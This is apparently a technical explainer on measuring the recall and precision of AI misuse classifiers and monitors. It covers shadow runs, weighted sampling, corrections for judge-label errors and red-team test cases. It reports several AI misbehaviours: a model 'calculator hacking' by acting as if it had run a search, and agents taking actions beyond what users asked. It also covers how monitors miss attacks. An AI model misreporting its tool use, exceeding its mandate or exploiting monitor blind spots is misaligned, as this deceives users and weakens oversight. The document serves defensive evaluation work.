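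The original figure is imprecise because it amounts to only about 19 conversations. It is also likely to be higher because it counts conversations, and a conversation with several queries has several chances to trigger a refusal. But it covers a narrower set of weapons, which lowers it. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider set, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

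Cunningham and colleagues also provide a fairer comparison, with their own implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The new system refused 0.050%, about a third less, so most of the 87% drop comes from the choice of baseline. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run.

These flag rates don't measure recall, which Cunningham and colleagues tested separately by paying people to attack the system (red-teaming). Labelling the queries on which the old and new systems disagreed would have shown which one caught more harm in ordinary traffic.

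### Replaying stored conversations

A team can also run the new classifier over stored exchanges. This works well for a classifier because the text is fixed. Replaying them to test a new main model is harder because the model will write different answers.

OpenAI calls its version of model replay Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next answer. A judge model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After the candidate's release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with those in live traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

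The predictions were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

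For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11. Those behaviours matter most for a release decision, but the team can't know in advance which they will be.

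To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the live rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and live environments rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

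A classifier team can use this check by replaying the old classifier on stored traffic and comparing the result with its live verdicts. If the old classifier flagged 10,080 exchanges live but only 9,000 in the replay, something in the replay must be wrong, e.g. the stored exchanges might lack part of the conversation history. Without the check, the same fault could lower the number of exchanges the new classifier flags in its replay, and the team could mistake the drop for less over-blocking.

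Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. A team that compares this month's flags from the new classifier with last month's from the old one could similarly mistake variation over time for a difference between the classifiers. Having both classifiers score the same exchanges removes this problem.

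Outside evaluators have to use older, public conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for behaviours linked to agents and tools, which WildChat hardly covers. A classifier for agent actions would need recent agent traffic.

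Sample size is the biggest obstacle to measuring rare harms. OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On the example service, the old classifier misses a harmful exchange once in every 500,000 exchanges, and the new one does so once in every million. A random replay of 200,000 exchanges would contain about two harmful ones and probably no misses.

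Replaying a classifier can get below that floor. Scoring stored text takes much less work than writing new answers and judging them, so a team may be able to score all of its traffic and send only the disagreements to reviewers. The team can then find harm that one classifier catches only 15 times in ten million exchanges. This method doesn't find attacks that fool both classifiers.

### What a silent run can't measure

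When the old classifier blocks an exchange, the new one may never receive the part of the answer that would have made it flag. This could explain some of the five harmful exchanges credited only to the old classifier on the example service. If the new one would have flagged three of them given the full answer, the real score would be 15 against 2.

The team can fill part of this gap by replaying the blocked requests offline. The main model answers them without a classifier, and the team then scores and labels the results. The team should generate several answers to each request, since the model may refuse once and comply the next time. The example service has about 10,000 of these requests a day, which is a manageable number.

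Agent sessions are harder to replay, because letting a blocked action run on a live system could cause the harm that the classifier prevented. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, in a test based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They used another model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% before the simulator had these extra resources. A classifier team could use a similar simulator to see what a blocked deletion would have destroyed.

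Because the new classifier doesn't block anything during a shadow run, the run gives no information about appeals, abandoned sessions or retries. Its count of false blocks may also differ from the count in live use. If the new classifier flags eight exchanges in a row during a harmless coding session, the log shows eight false positives, but in live use the first block might have moved the user to a weaker model or ended the session. Retries could instead raise the live count.

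A shadow run also doesn't test whether blocking works. Sharma and colleagues report that during red-teaming of an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow log would have recorded those flags as successful catches.

Attackers can't react to the new classifier either, and this probably makes it look better than it is. They have been able to test their methods against the old classifier and keep the ones that get through, so live traffic will contain many attacks that the old classifier is bad at catching. After the switch, attackers will have a reason to abandon the methods behind the 15 exchanges that only the new classifier caught and reuse those behind the 5 that only the old one caught. The advantage of 10 catches a day could shrink or reverse, and running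 the shadow test for longer wouldn't show this beforehand.

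## Choosing what to label and correcting label errors

A shadow run shows which classifier catches more harmful exchanges, but it doesn't measure either one's recall, because nobody has read the exchanges that both let through. On the example service there are 9,987,905 of these a day, and five are harmful. To estimate recall, the team has to label some of them, and it needs to know each exchange's chance of being selected. The labels will also contain mistakes, which can easily outnumber the harmful exchanges when harm is this rare.

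### Weighting by selection probability

Purely random sampling is very inefficient. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a 10% relative error takes about 10 million random samples. On the example service, that means labelling every exchange for a day.

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and labels a larger share of the groups where harm is more likely. A team can also sample in proportion to a risk score, so that each exchange has its own selection probability. Either way, the sample contains too much harm to represent the traffic. The team corrects for this by dividing each label by the exchange's selection probability. For example, a harmful exchange with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 if the team selects it and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one:

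(1/50) × 50 + (49/50) × 0 = 1

This holds for every exchange, so the weighted total is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. A poor risk score makes the total noisier but doesn't bias it. The method fails only for exchanges that have no chance of selection, since no weight can represent them.

The team also has to record each item's probability of being selected for labeling. Markov and colleagues collected training data by combining random samples with samples that their model scored as likely violations or was unsure about. They found up to 22 times as many violations in rare categories this way. Such a mixture works well for training a classifier, but the team can't use it to estimate how common violations are without the selection probabilities.

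### Random and weighted samples with the same budget

Suppose the team can label 10,000 exchanges a day and wants to estimate the total number of harmful ones. It ranks traffic by the higher of the two classifiers' scores, after converting them to a common scale, and calls the top 100,000 exchanges that neither classifier flagged "near misses". It might then divide its labels like this:

| Stratum | Exchanges | Harmful | Labels | Exchanges each label represents |
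|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by either classifier | 12,095 | 95 | 2,200 | 5.5 |
| Near misses | 100,000 | 4 | 1,300 | 77 |
| Low scores | 9,887,905 | 1 | 6,500 | 1,521 |

With a random sample of 10,000, the team would find no harmful exchanges on about nine days in ten and estimate a total of zero. On most of the other days it would find one and estimate 1,000. The standard error is about 316, three times the true total of 100. The stratified sample reduces it to about 47. A random sample would need about 425,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

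Nearly two-thirds of the labels go to exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. This looks wasteful, but it is close to the best division for estimating the total, which makes the labels in each stratum proportional to

√(exchanges in the stratum × harmful exchanges in the stratum)

If the team gave the low-score stratum only 100 labels and moved the rest to the other two strata, each low-score label would represent almost 99,000 exchanges. The standard error would rise to about 315, and stratifying would no longer have any benefit.

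In practice, the team doesn't know how many harmful exchanges each stratum contains. It can guess from a pilot or last month's labels, and a bad guess will make the final estimate less precise but won't bias it.

### Pinterest's sampling system

Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The paper defines prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so posts with more views count for more.

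Each day, the system gives every post a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero. Posts without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so new content can still be sampled. A post's probability p of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

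To sample from a stream of tens of millions of posts, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U) / weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. High-weight posts tend to have small results, so they are more likely to be kept. The system never has to hold the full list in memory.

A judge model then labels each sampled post 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The system estimates prevalence with the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator:

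prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) ÷ sum of (views / p)

With both exponents at 1 and a negligible ε, the views cancel and each post ends up with a weight of 1/score. Suppose a sample contains four posts with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first breaks the policy. The estimate is

(1/0.9) ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.1) = 1.1 / 23.1 ≈ 5%

The unweighted share would be 25%. If the violating post had instead been one of those with a score of 0.1, the estimate would be 43%.

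Effective sample size is a standard warning sign for uneven weights like these. Kish's formula for it, where a is the weight of each sampled item, is

effective sample size = (sum of a)² ÷ sum of a²

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of items. The four posts above have an effective sample size of 2.6. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it can't show how much precision a sample gains by including more violations. For example, the example service's stratified sample has an effective sample size of about 6,600, compared with 10,000 for the random sample, but its estimate is far more precise.

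### How far scores should steer the sample

A higher γ puts more violations in the sample but makes the weights less even. Dobi and colleagues tested this trade-off on 300,000 simulated posts, drawing 500 samples of 10,000 labels at each setting.

| γ | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 1.85 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 43% |
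| 2 | about 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1% |

Of the four values of γ, 4 gave the least precise estimate, even though violations made up 20% of its sample, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1 and 0.5% at γ = 0. A handful of low-score posts had such large weights that they determined the result. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

They also tested what happens when the score gets worse at separating violations from other posts. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% when the deterioration was moderate and 63% when it was severe. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations in the sample.

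On live traffic, adding the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy's prevalence from one week to the next. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so other teams can't use these figures to calculate how many labels they would need.

A team comparing classifiers can drop the views from the formula, since each exchange counts once. If the team uses only the old classifier's scores, the harmful exchanges that only the new one catches may have low scores and therefore very large weights. The estimate of the new classifier's recall would then be unbiased but noisy. Using the higher of the two classifiers' scores for each exchange avoids this.

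### Estimating what both classifiers miss

Suppose the team wants to know how many harmful exchanges both classifiers miss. For 30 days, it uses all 10,000 of its daily labels on exchanges that neither classifier flagged, half on those that scored just below a flagging threshold and half on those with low scores.

The team labels 150,000 of the month's 3 million near misses, so each label represents 20 exchanges. It would expect to find about six harmful exchanges in this sample, which gives an estimate of 6 × 20 = 120 for the month, or four a day. Adding the 95 a day that at least one classifier catches gives a total of 99 harmful exchanges a day. The estimated recall is then 80/99 (81%) for the old classifier and 90/99 (91%) for the new one, both close to the true values.

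The low-score stratum is much harder to measure. It contains about 297 million exchanges over the month, so each of its 150,000 labels represents about 1,980 exchanges. Only 30 of the 297 million are harmful, and there is about a 98.5% chance that the team will find none of them. If the team finds none, the rule of three still allows up to about 200 harmful low-score exchanges a day. At that rate, the old classifier's recall would be 27% and the new one's 30%.

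If the team happened to find one harmful exchange that both classifiers missed, that single label would add about 66 harmful exchanges a day to the estimate. The old classifier's estimated recall would fall from 81% to 48% and the new one's from 91% to 55%. The ratio between the two recalls would not change, because the added exchanges count as misses for both classifiers. A team that only needs to choose between the classifiers can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about these shared misses than one that has promised a particular level of recall.

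The team should check the label carefully but not discard it as an outlier, because the estimate is only unbiased if rare finds like this count in full. Pinterest calculates how much each sampled post moves the estimate. When prevalence rises unexpectedly, it relabels the same posts and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the rise. If the harmful exchange is real, the team can report a wide interval and look for similar exchanges, perhaps by giving them their own stratum in the next sample.

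Teams often calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled data and measures how much the estimate varies. If the labelled sample from the low-score stratum contains no harmful exchanges, no resample will contain any either, and the bootstrap will wrongly show no uncertainty about that stratum. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the stratum's rate of harmful exchanges.

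Resampling individual exchanges also makes the interval too narrow when one person sends many similar attacks, so the team should resample whole accounts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples whole papers when comparing peer reviews, because reviews of the same paper are related.

### How label errors inflate prevalence

So far, every label has been correct. Real labellers, whether people or judge models, have their own recall and false positive rate. The prevalence they measure follows the same formula as a classifier's flag rate:

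measured prevalence = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Take a true prevalence of 0.1% and a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.19%

The measured prevalence is nearly twice the true prevalence, and about half of the exchanges labelled harmful are harmless. On the example service, where the true prevalence is 0.001%, the same labeller's errors would give a measured prevalence of about 0.101%, about 100 times the true figure.

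False positives matter more than misses here because the labeller sees far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. In the 0.1% example, halving the false positive rate would lower the measured prevalence by about 0.05 percentage points. Recall would have to fall from 90% to about 40% to have the same effect. Pinterest therefore writes its judge model's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

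Large sampling weights magnify these errors. In the earlier stratified sample, a labeller with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly label about 6.5 of the 6,500 low-score exchanges as harmful. Each represents 1,521 exchanges, so together they would add nearly 10,000 harmful exchanges to an estimate that should be about 100. The simplest remedy is for experts to check every exchange that the judge model labels harmful, about 26 a day across the whole sample. This would remove nearly all the false positives, but it would not find the harmful exchanges that the judge labels harmless.

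Label errors bias the comparison between classifiers, because the classifiers flag different numbers of harmless exchanges. In the disagreement set, the new classifier's 2,000 harmless flags give the judge fewer chances to make a mistake than the old one's 7,000. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the judge would count 15.5 extra catches for the new classifier and 11.5 for the old one, so the measured advantage would be 4 instead of the true 10. With a 1% false positive rate, the counts would be 33.5 and 74.5, and the old classifier would appear better. The judge's error rate will probably be higher on these exchanges than on ordinary traffic, because each one was suspicious enough for at least one classifier to flag.

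A change of judge can also be mistaken for a change in the traffic. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, recall for individual judge models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. A team should therefore use the same judge version and instructions for both classifiers.

Human labels contain errors too. In the same tests, a majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Pinterest compares each judge model's labels with majority votes and a gold set labelled by policy experts before using the model to measure prevalence.

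Markov and colleagues found that random audits were a poor way to check labels for rare categories. They instead audited 10 examples that labellers had marked as violations and 10 that their model had scored as more likely than not to be violations. The second group helped them find violations that labellers had missed, but this method doesn't find violations that the model also missed.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

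If the team knows the labeller's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978:

prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With the earlier figures, it recovers the right answer:

(0.19% − 0.10%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.1%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to judge models, using human-labelled exchanges to estimate both error rates. Uncertainty in these estimates can make the corrected prevalence imprecise. Suppose experts confirm that 10,000 exchanges are harmless, and the judge model labels 10 of them harmful. The estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Across that interval, the corrected prevalence ranges from about 0.01% to 0.16%.

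The problem gets much worse as prevalence falls. On the example service, the team would need to know the judge's false positive rate to within about 0.0001 percentage points to keep the resulting error to a tenth of the true prevalence. If the rate is 0.1%, measuring it that precisely would take about a billion confirmed harmless exchanges. Having experts check the judge's positives takes far less work.

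The correction can fail in other ways:

- **The judge barely distinguishes harm.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge's recall is above its false positive rate. When the two are close, the formula divides by a very small number. For a judge with 20% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the correction multiplies any error in the measured prevalence by about five.
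- **The measured prevalence is below the false positive rate.** The formula then gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero. This is sensible for a single estimate, but averaging many such estimates would overstate prevalence, because the replacement only ever raises them.
- **The judge flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents in production that had a recall of about 20% and found no defects in one batch. No correction could recover the true rate from those labels, so the team needed labels from people.
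- **Error rates differ between groups.** Rates measured on red-team attacks may not apply to ordinary traffic. The score-weighted sample adds another complication, because the judge may find high-score exchanges harder. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates on a subset of the same sample, using the same weights.

Pinterest normally reports uncorrected prevalence. It applies the correction when the judge's estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the difference between the judge and human reviewers becomes large enough to look like a real change.

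### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine labels, without estimating the judge's recall and false positive rate separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for a version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate on the small set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

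The human labels give an unbiased starting estimate. The last part of the formula adjusts for luck in which exchanges ended up in the small set. If the judge finds a higher rate of harm in the large set than in the small one, the small set probably contained less harm than usual. λ controls how much weight this adjustment gets.

The team could use the method to estimate the old classifier's precision from ten days of flags. Suppose experts label a random 2,000 of the 100,800 flagged exchanges and find 16 harmful ones (0.8%). The judge model labels 38 of the same 2,000 harmful (1.9%), including 14 of those 16. It also labels 2.0% of the other 98,800 harmful. The best value of λ here is about 0.36, so the estimate is

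0.8% + 0.36 × (2.0% − 1.9%) ≈ 0.84%

The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for the human labels alone. Adding the judge's labels therefore reduces the error about as much as adding 900 expert labels would. The gain is modest for nearly 100,000 machine labels because most of the exchanges that the judge labelled harmful were harmless. If the team had set λ to 1, as the original version of the method does, the standard error would have been 0.26, and the estimate would have been less precise than one from the human labels alone.

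The method needs a human-labelled sample of the traffic the team wants to measure, drawn at random or with known selection probabilities, so a gold set of difficult cases isn't suitable. The sample also has to contain harmful exchanges. On the example service, 2,000 randomly chosen exchanges would contain only 0.02 harmful ones on average. The team could use a score-weighted sample instead, but then a single heavily weighted disagreement between the experts and the judge could dominate the correction.

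According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a team using the Rogan-Gladen correction can in principle reuse the judge's error rates to evaluate a different model, if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. That assumption is risky after the main model changes, because the new model may phrase harmful answers in ways the judge is more likely to miss.

### Shared blind spots

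These corrections require knowing what the judge misses, which is as hard to find as what the classifier misses. The comparison is especially misleading if both miss the same exchanges.

Suppose the judge labels all of a day's traffic on the example service with 90% recall and no false positives. If its misses are unrelated to the new classifier's, it will recognise 81 of the 90 harmful exchanges that the classifier caught and 9 of the 10 that it missed. The classifier's apparent recall will be 81/90, or 90%, which is correct. But if the judge misses the same 10 exchanges as the classifier, it will recognise all 90 that the classifier caught and none that it missed. The classifier's apparent recall will then be 100%, even though the judge's recall is still 90%.

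The old classifier would benefit less. It caught 75 of the 90 exchanges that this judge recognises, so its apparent recall would be 83%, and the new classifier's lead would appear to be 17 points instead of 10. A judge tends to favour a classifier that shares its mistakes, so a team should be wary of using a judge that has training data or a base model in common with only one of the classifiers.

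Research on judge models suggests that their errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge would mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements converts this to the equivalent number of independent judges:

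10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

Switching to a different kind of judge may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training habits, ambiguous rules or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, and the data couldn't separate these causes. When several judges all contradict a human label on a safety exchange, experts should review the policy as well as the label.

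### Anthropic's self-assessment

A system that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 shows why agreement with another classifier is different from recall. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The model then records whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse that work.

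At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 picked out 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model that works from written instructions, had marked as possible misuse. It picked out 94% of the conversations with a high priority for review. These percentages would equal recall only if the stronger classifier flagged every harmful conversation and no harmless ones.

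An invented example shows how far apart agreement and recall can be. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are harmful, and misses another 800 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, so agreement is 78%. If only 580 of those 780 are harmful, the fewest possible, and self-assessment flags none of the 800 that the stronger classifier missed, its recall is 580/1,600, or 36%. If all 780 are harmful and it also flags all of the missed 800, its recall is 1,580/1,600, or 99%.

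The result for high-priority cases has the same limitation. It is good evidence that self-assessment rarely misses serious harm that the stronger classifier recognises, but it excludes serious attacks that the stronger classifier doesn't recognise.

Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier had been one of those methods, a comparison based on its labels would have counted these discoveries as false positives. A new classifier can therefore score lower for finding harm that its predecessor missed.

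Training could make the overlap worse. According to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Self-assessment may therefore miss the same harms as that model. When researchers removed examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, it still caught nearly as much of the removed type as before, including more than 80% of the fraud. This suggests that it can recognise types of harm missing from its examples, but it doesn't show whether it can recognise harm that Mythos Preview would have labelled harmless.

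A 1% false positive rate would also be too high for self-assessment to supply final labels on the example service, because it would flag about 100,000 harmless exchanges a day. Self-assessment could still work well as a risk score for sampling. Experts would label some exchanges that it flagged and some that it didn't, and the team would weight each label according to its selection probability. The estimate of recall would then depend on the experts' judgement. If self-assessment consistently missed some kinds of harmful exchange, the estimate would be noisier but not biased.

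## Testing with planted cases and red teams

Sampling and labelling can only find harm that the traffic contains. A team that needs more harmful cases can write its own and plant them in the real traffic. The decision rule for the example service requires about 4,500 harmful cases. Collecting that many from traffic would take 45 days, and the team would still not find all the ones that both classifiers missed. If the team plants 4,500 cases, it has them immediately and knows about every miss.

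### Recall on the planted kind

Both classifiers can score the same planted cases, so the team can compare their results with McNemar's test, as in a shadow run. The comparison applies to real harm only if the planted cases resemble it.

Suppose the 100 harmful exchanges a day on the example service consist of 70 direct requests and 30 disguised ones. Direct requests are easier to write, so they make up 95% of the team's planted cases.

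| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on direct requests | 95% | 93% |
| Recall on disguised requests | 45% | 83% |
| Recall on the planted cases (95% direct) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Recall on real harm (70% direct) | 80% | 90% |

The planted test shows no difference, although the new classifier is 10 points better on real harm. Planting more cases in the same proportions wouldn't help. Reporting recall separately for each kind of harm would reveal the difference, but only for the kinds the team thought to plant.

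Software engineers in the 1970s added known bugs to programs and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real bugs remained. The same calculation would mislead the team. Dividing the old classifier's 80 real catches a day by its 92.5% recall on planted cases gives about 86 harmful exchanges, which implies about 6 misses a day when there are actually 20.

Planted cases can also be too similar to a classifier's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the published prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Its training data may have included published prompts, but the new prompts were also less explicit, which may explain part of the gap. A team that generates planted cases with the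 same tools as its training data risks overstating its classifier's performance.

### Inserting cases without causing harm

The safest method is to send planted cases straight to the two classifiers, without involving the main model. However, like a shadow run, this doesn't check that a flag leads to a block. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system from end to end. Some planted cases should therefore go through the whole live system, with a few precautions:

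- **Contain the results.** The team should discard any harmful answers and connect agents to dummy tools. *WES* (2020) describes how Facebook ran simulated bad actors on its real platform but isolated them from real users.
- **Mark the cases.** *Synthetic Monitoring* suggests using test accounts with recognisable email addresses, or adding a special header to each test request. The classifiers and reviewers must not see the marker, because they could learn to respond to it.
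- **Remove them from the statistics.** Planted cases should not count towards prevalence or precision, enter the training data or trigger reports about real users.

The last precaution matters even when planted cases are a tiny share of traffic. Spreading 4,500 cases over four weeks adds about 160 a day to the example service's 10 million exchanges. If the old classifier flagged 92.5% of them, its apparent precision would rise from 0.8% to 2.2%.

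### Planting cases for human reviewers

People often make the final decision on flagged exchanges, so a team may want to test these reviewers too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes such a test in a hospital's breast-cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow. They gave the cases fictitious identities and kept them out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on one, the system revealed that it was a test.

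The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in ways other than how common cancer was, but the results fit earlier experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare.

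Reviewers may miss a larger share of harmful exchanges when harm is rare, so a team that tests them on a mostly harmful batch may overestimate how many they catch at work. Evans and colleagues added cases slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. A classifier that scores each exchange separately doesn't have this problem, because its scores don't depend on how often harm occurs.

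Planted cases also have to look real. Many airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to measure how well security officers detect them. Officers caught about 88% of these fictional threats at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). But when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, 34% had visible artefacts or showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who spots an artefact gets credit for a detection without necessarily being able to find a real weapon.

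Generated requests can have artefacts too. They may be tidier than real attacks or state their purpose more openly. A team could check for this by asking reviewers or a model to try to tell planted cases from real ones, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated coding sessions.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The largest published test of this kind compared a classifier with people. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands one at a time. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with the cascade that screens the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

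The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

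| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A split of 800 to 6 is far too uneven to be chance. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw fewer prompts. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

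The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although most of the requested actions are probably safe. Developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

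The 89% figure is harder to apply elsewhere. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier might catch a smaller share of subtler ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the study repeated a few dozen, it tested the classifier on much less variety than 1,053 different commands would have provided. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

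People did much better in another simulation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach. The session was short, unwanted actions were common, and the descriptions were in plain language. Their blocking rate ranged from 12% for an unrequested call to the airport to 79% for a public post about the user's travels, so a single figure for how much harm people catch isn't a reliable baseline for a classifier.

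Yan also tested a design in which a model reviewed each action and referred doubtful ones to the user. The model referred all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Counting each referral as a catch would give the model a recall of 100%, though the system stopped only 54% of the unwanted actions. When a classifier escalates cases to people, the team should record both whether it flagged each planted case and what happened to the case afterward.

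### Apollo Research's retest

If developers see the planted cases, they can fix those failures without improving the classifier more generally. A held-out set, which the developers never see, guards against this. Anthropic used one in a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, before making auto mode the default.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. These attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. The pilot also used existing test sets and more dynamic attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and some recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

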